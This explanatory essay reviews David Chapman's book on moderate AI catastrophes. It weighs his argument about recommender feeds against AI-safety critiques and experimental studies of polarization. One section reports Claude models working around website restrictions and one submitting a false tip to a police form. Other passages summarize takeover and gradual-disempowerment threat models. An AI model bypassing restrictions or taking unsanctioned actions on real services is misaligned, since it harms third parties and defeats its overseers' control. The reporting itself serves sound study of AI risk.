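# David Chapman's "Better Without AI": the case that existing AI is already dangerous

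## The book and its claim that power, not intelligence, makes AI dangerous

*Better without AI* is a 2023 book by David Chapman about disasters that existing or near-future artificial intelligence (AI) could cause. Most writing on AI catastrophe concerns future machines that outthink humanity and wipe it out. Chapman looks at what he calls "moderate apocalypses", which stop short of extinction but do more damage than a disaster that kills a few million people. He puts "our history's worst wars and oppressions" at the upper end of this range. He thinks current AI could cause such a disaster without further technical advances, and he suggests seven kinds of action against it.

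The argument depends on a few technical terms. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from many numbers that a training procedure adjusts using examples, rather than from rules written by hand. A recommender system predicts what each user will respond to and uses the prediction to choose and order what that person sees, as in a social media feed. Companies commonly tune their feeds to increase engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, comments and viewing time. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks.

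### Chapman and the book's publication

Chapman earned an undergraduate degree in mathematics and then a doctorate in AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He also founded and later sold a biotech informatics company. In *About my sites*, he says he thinks this may explain his practical bent and his impatience with philosophy that describes the world as very different from how it looks. Most of his writing is in books that he gradually extends on the web. They include *Meaningness*, about meaning and meaninglessness, and *In the Cells of the Eggplant*, about what he calls meta-rationality, the skill of using systematic reasoning with attention to its context and purpose.

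Chapman's doctoral thesis is relevant to the AI book. *Vision, Instruction, and Action* (Chapman, 1990) described Sonja, a program that follows instructions while it acts on what it sees. MIT Press published the work as a book in 1991. Sonja played the video game Amazon from the same point of view as a human player. A journal notice of the book, in *Briefly Noted*, gives "the-car-which-is-about-to-hit-me" as an example of the kind of representation Chapman favoured, which identifies a thing by how it matters to the agent at that moment. At MIT, Chapman worked with a fellow student, Philip Agre, under the roboticist Rodney Brooks. The three became known for the view that behaviour emerges from a system's interactions with its surroundings, without a complete script. Chapman doesn't look for the danger of AI inside the machine's mind, which is unsurprising given that training.

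Chapman put the whole text of *Better without AI* on the web for free in 2023. Matt Arnold began reading it aloud on the audiobook podcast Fluidity on 20 August of that year, and Cloud Pattern Press published the 218-page paperback on 29 December. A technical companion on the same website, *Gradient Dissent*, contains Chapman's detailed criticism of neural networks. Chapman was writing when ChatGPT was new, and the AI that most people had knowingly used only produced text.

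### Between AI ethics and AI safety

Chapman places the book between two fields. He uses "AI ethics" to mean the study of how states and powerful companies use current AI to sort individuals unfairly, particularly where that repeats old patterns of discrimination. He uses "AI safety" to mean the study of extreme scenarios in which hypothetical future technology causes human extinction. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the blog Schneier on Security, described the safety camp's fear as one of a "godlike, superintelligent, ungovernable entity", but said its members were serious and counted Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in AI, among them.

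Chapman thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss either AI ethics or AI safety. He claims that the dangers that fall between the two fields are larger than those AI ethics deals with and more likely than those AI safety deals with.

The claim about size is true by definition, given where he sets the lower bound, but the claim about likelihood needs an argument. Any disaster that kills everyone also kills a great many people, so a large disaster of some kind must be at least as likely as extinction. It doesn't follow that a disaster that stops short of extinction is more likely than extinction itself. When the book was discussed on an online forum popular with AI safety researchers after it appeared, one member who broadly accepted the premise was unsure about this point, suggesting that very good and very bad outcomes might both be more likely than middling ones. Two years later, chavenet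 (2025) recommended the book on the discussion site MetaFilter in *Moderate apocalypses*, and a commenter there complained that Chapman doesn't ask how probable his scenarios are and so overrates some far-fetched ones.

The complaint seems fair, but Chapman has a second, better reason for working on moderate catastrophes. In the section "Superintelligence", he concedes that the extreme scenarios are possible in principle. He argues, however, that no one has any idea how to prevent them, whereas there are practical countermeasures against moderate catastrophes. This argument holds even if the odds are unknown.

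### The argument of the first chapter

The chapter starts with "Scary AI", Chapman's name for an imagined future AI that is supposed to be dangerous in a way current AI is not. He objects that no one can clearly explain the difference, and that the idea draws attention away from existing and near-future systems and from ways to prevent the harm they do. The security technologist Bruce Schneier recommended this part to his readers in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, on Schneier on Security.

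Many people have a strong intuition that real intelligence requires some special mental feature, such as self-awareness. In "Mind-like AI", Chapman replies that nobody has a coherent account of what this feature is or what it contributes to intelligent action. He would treat such qualities as matters of the observer's judgment, and therefore as mostly irrelevant to risk.

The best-known pessimists agree with him on this. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that superintelligence would kill everyone. Its companion website has a page titled *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, which answers "Not necessarily" and treats consciousness as a separate topic that the book leaves out. So "Mind-like AI" is a good reply to people who dismiss the danger because machines have no inner life, but it doesn't affect the main safety argument.

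The next candidate for what makes AI dangerous is its goals. Most apocalyptic stories feature an autonomous agent, an AI that pursues its own aims against human ones, and a common retort is that machines can't have real aims. In "Autonomous AI Agents", Chapman answers that agency is a nebulous notion, and that removing "real" agency from a scenario doesn't seem to remove the risk. Arnold's notes to that episode of Fluidity link to a video of white blood cells that look as if they were agents. Such a cell kills the bacterium it catches whether or not anyone credits it with a purpose. The notes also cite a 2021 report in which a US national commission recommended spending $32 billion a year on AI research, which, according to the notes, would greatly increase the agency of weapon systems. Such a weapon is dangerous to people in its target area whether or not it "really" intends to hit its target.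 Chapman also argues that dangerous agency need not resemble human agency at all, a point he needs later for his discussion of recommender systems.

"Motivation, Morals, and Monsters" is more hostile to the safety field. In it, Chapman (2023) argues that speculation about autonomous AI assumes simplistic theories of motivation and confuses them with theories of ethics. He warns that a system built on these ideas would be a monster. One idea he criticizes is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. The proposal uses an account of what would be good as a machine's motive. Human motives don't come from anything that simple, and Chapman sees no reason to expect that a machine with such a motive would behave well.

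Chapman reaches the chapter's conclusion in the last step of his argument, the section that Arnold recorded as Fluidity's *Fear Power, Not Intelligence* (2023). He argues that superintelligence should frighten people only to the extent that it confers superpowers. He complains that writers on AI risk usually assume it would, and rarely examine which powers these would be or how they would arise. One explanation they do offer is an analogy with chimpanzees. Humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees and so have powers that chimpanzees can't imagine, and something more intelligent than humans would likewise have powers that we can't imagine.

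Chapman answers that for hundreds of thousands of years, humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Technologies that made a large difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently because culture evolved. The industrial revolution came from a change in what people could get hold of and use, and almost certainly not from a rise in innate intelligence.

From this he concludes that AI is dangerous when it creates large pools of power that nobody checks, whether a government, a company or a program ends up using them. He therefore advises picking a specific, plausible power and guarding against the specific harm it could do. His clearest example is breaking into computers, because many stories of AI doom depend on it and few computer systems are secure.

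### Whether intelligence brings power

The safety side has a good answer to the chimpanzee passage. Chapman's chronology shows that intelligence was not enough by itself to make humans powerful, but not that it was unnecessary. Chimpanzees had the same hundreds of thousands of years and built no industry. *Liberty by Design*, an online book about AI and government, gives the more usual account, in which people used their intelligence first to outsmart prey, then to design weapons, and finally to create science and industry, with each step making the next easier.

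Even if Chapman is right that human power comes mostly from culture, a computer might speed up much of the process that produces it. That process consists of many people trying things, keeping what succeeds and teaching it to others. *Deadly by Default* argues that the owners of a system that could compress "hundreds or thousands of years of human effort into an afternoon" could use it to find out which actions would achieve any goal they liked. A machine that fast could repeat the process quickly, starting from everything people have already written down, and would not need to be as much cleverer than a person as a person is than a chimpanzee.

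Later in the book, Chapman replies that progress requires experiments, and he argues that the ways people have suggested for AI to speed them up appear mistaken. His reply is strong in medicine, where a trial takes as long as the patients take to recover, but weak in software, where a trial takes seconds and runs on the same machines as the AI. Yet Chapman himself locates one of the most dangerous powers in software.

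Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "intelligence". Motherboard's *Superintelligence and fear mongering* states that "intelligence confers power" and defines intelligence as the ability to acquire and use effective means to some end, which makes the statement close to a tautology. Chapman means something narrower, the innate mental ability that barely changed while human power grew enormously. A safety advocate who uses the wider definition can show that intelligence confers power, but must then argue that AI will have intelligence in that sense, including access to means.

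Chapman also makes fun of extreme doom scenarios. In his example, an AI improves itself very rapidly, solves physics in seconds and kills everyone with nanomachines. A reviewer on the forum agreed that these leaps invite scepticism, and noted the usual reply that nanomachines are only one illustration and a more plausible weapon would work. The reviewer wasn't sure it would, because even the best substitute, an engineered virus, seemed more likely to cause mass suffering than extinction.

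A stronger version of the safety argument doesn't depend on any particular weapon. The campaign group PauseAI, in *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, argues that an AI with almost any goal, whether calculating pi or curing cancer, would do better with more resources, so it would have reason to take over other computers and perhaps later build its own. Soares, speaking on the podcast Clearer Thinking, adds that developers grow their systems more than they design them and can do little to make them care about good things. He argues that very capable machines would then rearrange the world for odd purposes of their own, and "we die as a side effect". Ruling out nanomachines doesn't refute this argument, but Chapman's practical complaint still applies, because an argument that specifies no particular power gives people nothing specific to defend.

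The forum reviewer also said that Chapman is too quick to dismiss alignment theory, the research on how to make an AI's aims match human ones, as abstract and unconcerned with plausibility. The reviewer thought this dismissal helps win over readers who distrust long chains of deduction about doom, but distorts the facts. The criticism has some merit, because if nobody knows how to prevent the worst outcomes, that could just as easily be a reason to do more of the research.

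In the introduction, Chapman writes that people have assembled a few dozen reasonably detailed, plausible bad scenarios for AI and "zero that lead to good outcomes", and that AI should be shut down unless someone finds a specific beneficial path. Another reader flatly denied this, citing the natural abstraction hypothesis as one reason for hope. This is the conjecture that very different minds that learn about the same world arrive at much the same concepts. If it's true, an AI may already have a usable concept of what people care about, and engineers would only have to point the AI at that concept.

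That is a reason for optimism about one step, but it is not yet the detailed path that Chapman asked for. His demand is lopsided, though. Detailed good scenarios will always be scarcer than bad ones, because they need nearly everything to go right, while a bad scenario needs only one thing to go wrong. Nobody in 1750 could have written a convincing good scenario for industrial society. Later in the book, Chapman supplies part of one for AI himself when he recommends narrow AI for particular technical tasks as probably feasible, useful and safe.

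### The dispute in 2026

Since Chapman wrote the book, AI systems have begun to take actions as well as produce text. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (Fortune, October 2026) describes one case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site in July. The site marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

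Much of this fits Chapman's argument. We can see what went wrong without deciding whether Claude meant to mislead the police. The problem in the Philadelphia case was that the model had a live internet connection and a public form to fill in. Superior intelligence was hardly the problem, since the model was one of Anthropic's smaller ones. Anthropic's immediate remedy also fits his argument, because suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations took away a power without addressing the model's motives.

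The workarounds are better evidence for his critics. A system that treats a restriction as an obstacle to finishing its task is doing on a small scale what PauseAI and Soares warn about. In these cases intelligence does lead to access, and a more capable system would get around more restrictions. But Anthropic called the impact minimal, and incidents this small can't settle a dispute about apocalypses of any size. They look more like "the quite annoying machines" that Brooks, quoted by Schneier, predicted would come long before the malevolent ones.

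The book has aged worst on timing. Chapman calls it futile to ask when Scary AI will arrive, saying that nobody has a coherent description of it and that a prediction wouldn't be useful anyway. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now works with descriptions definite enough that a forecast can turn out wrong. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before that update, even the author with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The authors now give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

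The forecasters have just revised these forecasts substantially, but the forecasts are still useful in exactly the way Chapman denied. Someone who expects such systems next year will choose different precautions from someone who expects them in 2050, and a safeguard that takes ten years to build is worth much less to the first person.

The forecasts don't settle how capability becomes power, so Chapman's question is still the right one to ask. Many people who take superintelligence seriously now ask it too. The Clearer Thinking episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) raises the "unprecedented concentration of power" that whoever controlled such a system would have. A shorter edition of *Liberty by Design* warns that a government which automates its military and executive branch without strengthening its checks and balances may leave its citizens permanently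 unfree. Both dangers could arise even if the AI obeys the people who control it. If AI does take over the work of the best AI researchers in 2027, the company that owns it will hold the first large concentration of power.

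## How recommender systems could break institutions, according to the book

The book's main example of unchecked power is the power to decide what people see online, which a handful of companies already hold. Chapman calls them Mooglebook, a joint name for the big technology companies that depend on advertising and the recommender systems they run. In the chapter "Apocalypse now", he argues that AI is already doing harm and sketches several ways the harm could grow into a disaster.

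### Harm that nobody intends

The argument depends on Chapman's earlier point that agency can be dangerous without resembling human agency. In the section that Arnold recorded as Fluidity's *Diverse Forms Of Agency* (2023), he warns that people who look only for human-like agents may overlook AIs "causing agent-like harms in inhuman ways".

A company's recommender system, trained only to raise engagement, can do what a hostile government might do to weaken a rival country. It can find out which disputes make citizens angriest, show each citizen the posts most likely to enrage them, and reward the people who write those posts. This can happen without anyone involved wanting to weaken the country. The engineers want higher engagement, the advertisers want customers, and the users want to be amused or listened to.

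Chapman's language sometimes goes further than this argument. He calls the chapter's first section "At war with the machines", and Fluidity's summary of a later section describes "unimaginably powerful evil artificial intelligences" controlling our brains. "War" and "evil" both suggest intention, which his mechanism doesn't need, so a reader can discount the rhetoric and still accept the mechanism.

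The name Mooglebook also leaves Chapman open to the complaint that he defines AI too broadly. In a MetaFilter discussion that chavenet started in January 2025, one commenter objected that Chapman counts corporate behaviour, web advertising and various social ills as "AI", and treats even a shop's suggestions to its customers as dangerous. Another, who was still reading the book, asked whether the root evil was then simply capitalism.

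Part of this complaint is easy to answer. Software that learns from millions of examples to predict what each person will click on is AI in the ordinary technical sense, and it lets the advertising business do something new. A newspaper editor who wants to sell outrage has to give all readers the same front page, while a recommender system can give each reader a different one and change it as soon as the reader reacts. The rest of the complaint is stronger because it affects the remedy. If companies chase engagement because they depend on advertising, they would chase it just as hard with a more reliable and better understood algorithm, and probably with more success.

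### From personal data to hostile belief systems

Companies record what people click on, watch and buy. According to Fluidity's summary of the book, the resulting databases are a main resource for harmful AI. A program learns from these records to estimate how likely a given user is to respond to a given post, and the company decides how much each kind of response is worth.

An invented example shows how much can depend on that decision. Suppose that a feed gives each post this score:

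P(like) + 10 × P(comment)

Here P(like) and P(comment) are the predicted probabilities that the user will like the post and comment on it. A calm post with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.01 scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. An angry post with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.05 scores 0.06 + 0.50 = 0.56. The feed shows the angry post first, even though the user is less likely to like it.

The angry post would win even with a weight much smaller than 10. If a comment counts *w* times as much as a like, the calm post scores 0.10 + 0.01*w* and the angry one 0.06 + 0.05*w*, so the angry post wins whenever *w* is greater than 1. The formula has no term for anger, and the engineers may never have thought about it. Perhaps they valued comments because they seemed to be a sign of real conversation.

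Then people adjust to the feed. Someone who publishes an angry post and a calm one can see that the angry one reached far more readers, and doesn't need to know the formula to write more like it. Even if no writer changes, readers see more of the angry writers and less of the calm ones. Journalists, campaigners and politicians have the strongest reasons to adapt, since their work depends on attention. By this stage people are writing the material, trying out variations and recruiting others, which is most of what the machine would do in a story about Scary AI.

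Chapman also discusses fuzzing, a computer security technique in which a tester gives a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it fail. This can find weaknesses without anyone having to understand them beforehand. A feed can do something similar to a society. Millions of people post whatever occurs to them, the system promotes what gets a reaction, and it eventually finds the disputes that people are worst at handling.

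According to Chapman, recommender systems unintentionally produce "artificial ideology", his term for a viral political belief system. People soon forget a single angry post, but a belief system lasts longer because it can supply a new reason for anger every day and a permanent enemy. It lasts longest if followers also learn in advance to dismiss criticism as the enemy's propaganda. Followers who mostly see posts they agree with seldom meet a good counterargument, and when they do, they already have a reason to ignore it. Such beliefs can crowd out more accurate ones without anyone designing them to, much as resistant bacteria take over a hospital ward where doctors use a lot of antibiotics.

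Another commenter on chavenet's thread stopped finding the book convincing at the passages on fuzzing and artificial ideologies, which they took as the mark of a "Computer Guy with a Theory That Solves Everything". They also thought that Chapman "wildly underestimates how adaptable humans are".

If users of the invented feed grew tired of the angry post and their chance of commenting on it fell from 0.05 to 0.01, its score would drop to 0.16 and the calm post would come first, without any engineer having to step in. But the system adapts too. It learns from the new behaviour and puts a different angry post first, perhaps on a subject that people haven't yet learned to distrust. Users who adapt by leaving may even make the feed worse for those who stay, because the system then learns from a group that is easier to provoke.

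People may still win this race, as they have more or less won it against spam, but the objection holds only if they win it quickly. Europeans also adapted to the printing press, but only after more than a century of religious wars to which printed polemic contributed.

### How institutions stop working

In the introduction, Chapman writes that AI might end the world but will more likely "crush our ability to make sense of the world", and with it our ability to act. His case that an unpleasant internet could lead to catastrophe depends on this claim.

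Acting together requires some agreement about what is happening. A health department that wants to stop an outbreak needs doctors to report cases, a legislature to pay for vaccines and residents to take them. If these groups disagree about whether the outbreak is real and who caused it, they will treat the department's instructions as moves in a political fight. The outbreak then spreads even though the department still has its staff, budget and legal powers.

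The introduction describes how this would look from inside the institutions. Governments take radical actions that "make no sense to their own leaders". Companies can't follow their own strategies, university curricula become bizarre and irrelevant, and once-respected information sources publish persuasive nonsense. Some of this goes well beyond feeds. An institution can become incoherent because its members no longer share a picture of the world, or because it has handed its decisions to software that none of them understands. Chapman doesn't separate these two causes. In 2023 he had much more evidence for the first, since feeds had been running for years and fluent text generators were new.

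Chapman describes a situation in which even the people who make government decisions don't understand them. That is worse than the situation today, when, as a reader on the AI safety forum pointed out, most people don't understand much of what governments decide.

The MetaFilter critic who raised adaptability also thought that the idea of recommenders causing an apocalypse "relies on an overly-online view of human behavior", and that Chapman's view of political institutions was too deterministic to fit history. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because if legislators, their staff and the reporters who cover them all spend their days on the feeds, a legislature could stop functioning even if most citizens ignore them.

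The second objection, that many institutions need very little shared understanding, is harder to answer. A tax office can collect money from people who despise one another and disagree about nearly everything, because they only need to follow a procedure. Legislatures and health departments depend on persuasion and trust, so Chapman's mechanism is a serious threat to them and a much smaller one to tax offices and land registries. If only institutions like legislatures and health departments fail, a society has a chance to recover.

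### Whether the companies could stop it

In "Who is in control of AI?", Chapman suggests that it may already be too late to shut down the existing systems that could destroy civilization. This claim is odd because companies own these systems and can change them. In the invented example, an engineer could cut the weight on comments from 10 to 0.5, and the calm post would then score higher, 0.105 to 0.085.

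Chapman says elsewhere that most of the money for AI research comes from the advertising industry, which helps to explain his doubt. The companies that would have to give up engagement depend on it for their income. In the example, the angry post gets 50 comments for every thousand people who see it, and the calm one gets 10. A company that changed its formula would lose those 40 extra comments and some of the time people spend writing and answering them, and a rival that kept the old formula might gain them. Executives who accepted that loss would have to explain it to their shareholders.

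Chapman also writes in the introduction that we "don't know how our AI systems work" or what broader effects they will have. A real feed depends on far more than two probabilities and one weight. A company that wanted to stop spreading a hostile belief system would first have to work out which parts of its own software were sustaining it. By then, the belief system's followers might see any change as the attack they had been told to expect.

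David Auerbach, a software engineer who has worked for Google and Microsoft, reaches a similar conclusion in his book *Meganets*. In an interview for TechFirst's *Artificial intelligence out of control?*, he said these systems are more like the weather, a chaotic system that people cope with, than like recipes that programmers can debug.

Comparing recommender systems to the weather is a little too generous to the companies, which own the systems, make money from them and can switch them off. Chapman and Auerbach make it plausible that control is expensive and imprecise, but not that it is gone. A law that applied to every company would remove the fear of losing users to a rival, at least within one country. Chapman himself can't think the situation hopeless, since he goes on to propose remedies. The notes to the audiobook of his chapter also recommend an interview with the computer scientist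 Stuart Russell as an introduction to research on "recommender alignment". This research tries to make a recommender system's objective match what is good for people, which would have little point if nobody could change the systems.

### The disaster scenarios

Chapman is more confident about the present than about what comes next. Scenarios in which AI degrades critical institutions to the point of collapse seem to him "not just likely, but well under way", as quoted by Fluidity. The book's blurb states as fact that AI systems we can't understand are "already making major social and cultural decisions for us". Next, he suggests, people may sink into helplessness, or revolt against the machines and destroy systems they need to survive. He writes that AI "might potentially" cause extinction, but thinks the damage is more likely to reach the level of the last century's dictatorships, genocides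 and world wars.

Even if we accept all of Chapman's evidence that decay is "well under way," we can't tell from it how close any institution is to collapse. A bridge can rust for decades without falling down, and an inspector who finds rust still has to determine how much weight the bridge can bear.

One of Chapman's scenarios requires only a mild extrapolation from the technology of 2023. As the forum reviewer summarized it, companies tune text generators for engagement, the output provokes people into political activism, and the activism leads to world war. People would fight the war with weapons they already have, so no AI would have to invent or control one. The chapter also explores a possible path to human extinction in the near term. Extinction is much harder to bring about than war, since it requires that no one survive anywhere, and Chapman's ranking of the outcomes reflects this.

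Chapman also mentions "Sort by Controversial", a 2018 short story by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. In the story, programmers train a model on Reddit posts and have it write the most controversial statements it can. Each statement seems obviously true to some people and outrageous to others, so neither side can believe the other is sincere. The programmers try one on themselves, and the resulting quarrel wrecks their company.

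The story is useful to Chapman because its model has a single narrow skill and no plans. The feed in the invented example has a weaker form of the same skill. It can find posts that people will argue about, but only after someone has written them. A company that connected a text generator to the feed's scores would no longer need people to write the posts first. Statements as powerful as Alexander's may not exist, however. Real quarrels usually need a history and a grievance as well as the right wording, while an author can make a fictional statement as divisive as they like.

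Another forum reader was ready to reject the second detailed scenario as absurd, then learned from the next section, "Social collapse: apocalyptic incoherence", that Chapman had made it absurd on purpose. The joke is partly serious, because if the disaster consists of people losing the ability to make sense of events, an accurate account written in advance wouldn't make much sense either. Many real political events would have sounded like bad satire ten years earlier.

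This argument is too convenient, though, because a scenario is very hard to criticize if its implausibility counts in its favour. Chapman's better defence is that the scenarios are preparation, since he thinks it wise to "anticipate possible harms in as much detail as possible". Detail helps people see where they could intervene, but it also makes each scenario less probable. A scenario with five uncertain steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, has only about a 17 per cent chance of coming true as written.

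The chain from personal data to broken institutions is stronger than that, because its early steps are hardly in doubt. Companies collect the data, their systems learn from it, and people learn what gets attention. Nearly all the uncertainty is in the last two steps, where the feeds spread hostile belief systems and those belief systems make institutions fail.

### Later accounts of slow failure

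Two years after the book, Jan Kulveit and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any sudden takeover. The blog post *signal boost autumn 2025* (2025) summarizes the idea as how even "dumb" AI could take over humanity. The paper argues that governments and economies serve people fairly well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, the public loses much of its leverage. A state that gets its revenue from automated companies, for example, has less reason to keep its citizens content. The paper makes a similar argument about culture, and argues that losing influence in one area would speed up the loss in others.

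Like Chapman, Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that requires neither malicious people nor an AI with a plan, and they also think competition would make it hard to stop. But the mechanisms are nearly opposite. Mooglebook's systems depend on people to write the posts and have the arguments, whereas in *Gradual Disempowerment* the trouble starts when people are no longer needed. Chapman expects institutions that can't act, while Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that might work very efficiently but serve the people they govern less and less. Chapman's argument has the advantage that the systems he describes were already in use when he wrote. The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* gets stronger as AI takes over more work, and it doesn't depend on how gullible or quarrelsome people are.

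In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give more reason for patience. Chapman can't easily dismiss them as complacent, since he cites earlier work by Kapoor and Narayanan in the technical companion to his book. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. A hospital or a ministry has to reorganize its work before a new tool makes much difference, which gives people time to notice what is going wrong.

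This is a good reply to the half of Chapman's argument in which institutions hand over their decisions to AI, because institutions have to choose to do that and most of them are slow, but it is a poor reply to the half about feeds. Recommender systems affect a legislature even if it never adopts one, because voters, donors and journalists adopted them years ago. The legislature's slowness then becomes part of the problem, because feeds can change from day to day, much faster than it can change its rules of procedure. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call for institutional reform and regard societal resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. If Chapman is right about feeds, the institutions that most need reform will find it hardest to agree on reforms.

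## What experiments show about feeds and political hostility

Chapman's argument requires that recommender systems make people more hostile to their political opponents. If feeds only revealed hostility that already existed, changing them would do little to protect a legislature or a health department. Since 2020, researchers have tested on real users whether feeds increase hostility.

The experiments usually measure affective polarization, which means dislike of people who support the opposing party. Participants often rate those supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Many papers report effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely people differ on a scale. A shift of 0.1 SD would move someone from the middle of a population to above about 54 per cent of it.

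### The 2020 election studies

The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. Academics ran them with Meta, which owns both platforms, and the first four papers came out in July 2023.

In one experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users for three months. They randomly assigned some of them a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, and left the rest with Meta's ranking. According to *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), a news article from Princeton SPIA, the policy school where Guess taught, people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms but didn't become significantly more or less polarized.

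On Facebook, though, the chronological feed cut uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). If both kinds of content make people hostile, the two changes could have cancelled each other out. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* also objects to using the chronological feed as a baseline, because the result depends on what goes into it. A feed containing only friends' original posts would probably perform very differently.

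In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the idea that people become hostile because they hear mostly from their own side. For three months, Facebook ranked posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feeds of a randomly chosen half of 23,377 users. Such posts made up 36.2 per cent of what this group saw, against 53.7 per cent in the control group. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarization, and the team could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations in either direction.

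This result is strong evidence against the echo chamber theory but weaker evidence against Chapman, whose mechanism depends on anger. Uncivil posts fell only from 3.15 to 2.81 per cent of what people saw, so the experiment changed whom people heard from much more than how angry those people sounded.

Other experiments in the same project also found no effect on polarization. One removed all reshared posts from Facebook feeds for three months, which reduced people's knowledge of the news but did not change their polarization. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) found that removing political adverts for six weeks before the election had no detectable effect on polarization in experiments with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users.

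Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) presented the first results as further evidence that its platforms' key features don't "alone" cause harmful polarization. Few critics had claimed that they did so alone. Michael Wagner, the outside professor who assessed the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

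### The dispute over Meta's ranking changes

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) made a more specific criticism in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* They pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to slow the spread of false claims of voter fraud. These "break-glass" changes altered the control group's feed partway through the chronological-feed experiment, and the paper by Guess and colleagues didn't mention them. Using separate Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent while the changes could have been in force.

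Guess and colleagues had reported that untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent less common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes lowered the algorithmic feed's share of such content by 24 per cent throughout the experiment, then without them that share would have been 0.591 / 0.76 = 0.78 of the chronological feed's, or only 22 per cent less. The calculation is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the periods don't match exactly. It suggests that Facebook's ordinary ranking still reduced such content, but by much less than Guess and colleagues implied.

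In the original paper, the researchers acknowledged that their results might have differed if they had compared Meta's ranking with a different alternative. That caveat concerns the feed they gave to the treatment group, whereas the complaint is about the feed everyone else had. Neil Malhotra, one of the paper's authors, comes closer to answering the complaint in Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*, where he points out that the research covers only the algorithms of autumn 2020. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but it also means that the result may not apply to Facebook in an ordinary month.

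Bagchi and colleagues measured people's exposure to news, not their hostility, so they haven't shown that the ordinary ranking polarizes anyone. But if the emergency changes made the feed calmer, the experiment compared the chronological feed with an unusually mild version of Facebook and would understate any harm from the ordinary ranking.

### Experiments on X

Researchers who study X, formerly Twitter, have mostly worked without the company's help, using browser extensions that can record or reorder a feed. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated both sets, mixed in random order.

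The tweets the algorithm chose were 0.24 SD more hostile towards the reader's political opponents. Among political tweets, those it chose were 0.75 SD angrier, a large difference. Users felt 0.17 SD worse about the other side after reading the algorithm's tweets. They were also less likely to want the kind of political tweets it had picked, so the ranking does more than give people what they have asked for.

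Users' own preferences also contribute to the hostility. When the researchers re-sorted the tweets by what users said they wanted to see, hostility fell, but almost entirely because users saw fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

Milli and colleagues recorded reactions to single tweets, which may fade within minutes. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed what 1,256 participants saw on X for a week in the summer of 2024, during the US election campaign. A language model scored each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four of them. After three days without changes, a browser extension moved flagged posts down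 the feed for one group and inserted extra ones for another. Each group had its own control group.

People who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their control group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). The paper equates these effects with about three years of the national trend in polarization.

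This is the best evidence that the content of a feed can change how people feel about their opponents, but both intervals come close to zero. It is also odd that cutting exposure by 91 per cent and raising it by 23 per cent had effects of about the same size, although the intervals are wide enough that the true effects could differ considerably. The final survey came the day after the experiment, so the warmth may not have lasted.

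Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but political posts flagged as hostile got no more than moderate ones, which is awkward for Chapman. This suggests that a system optimized for engagement would promote political posts in general. It would promote hostility as a side effect, because about a third of the political posts people saw were hostile.

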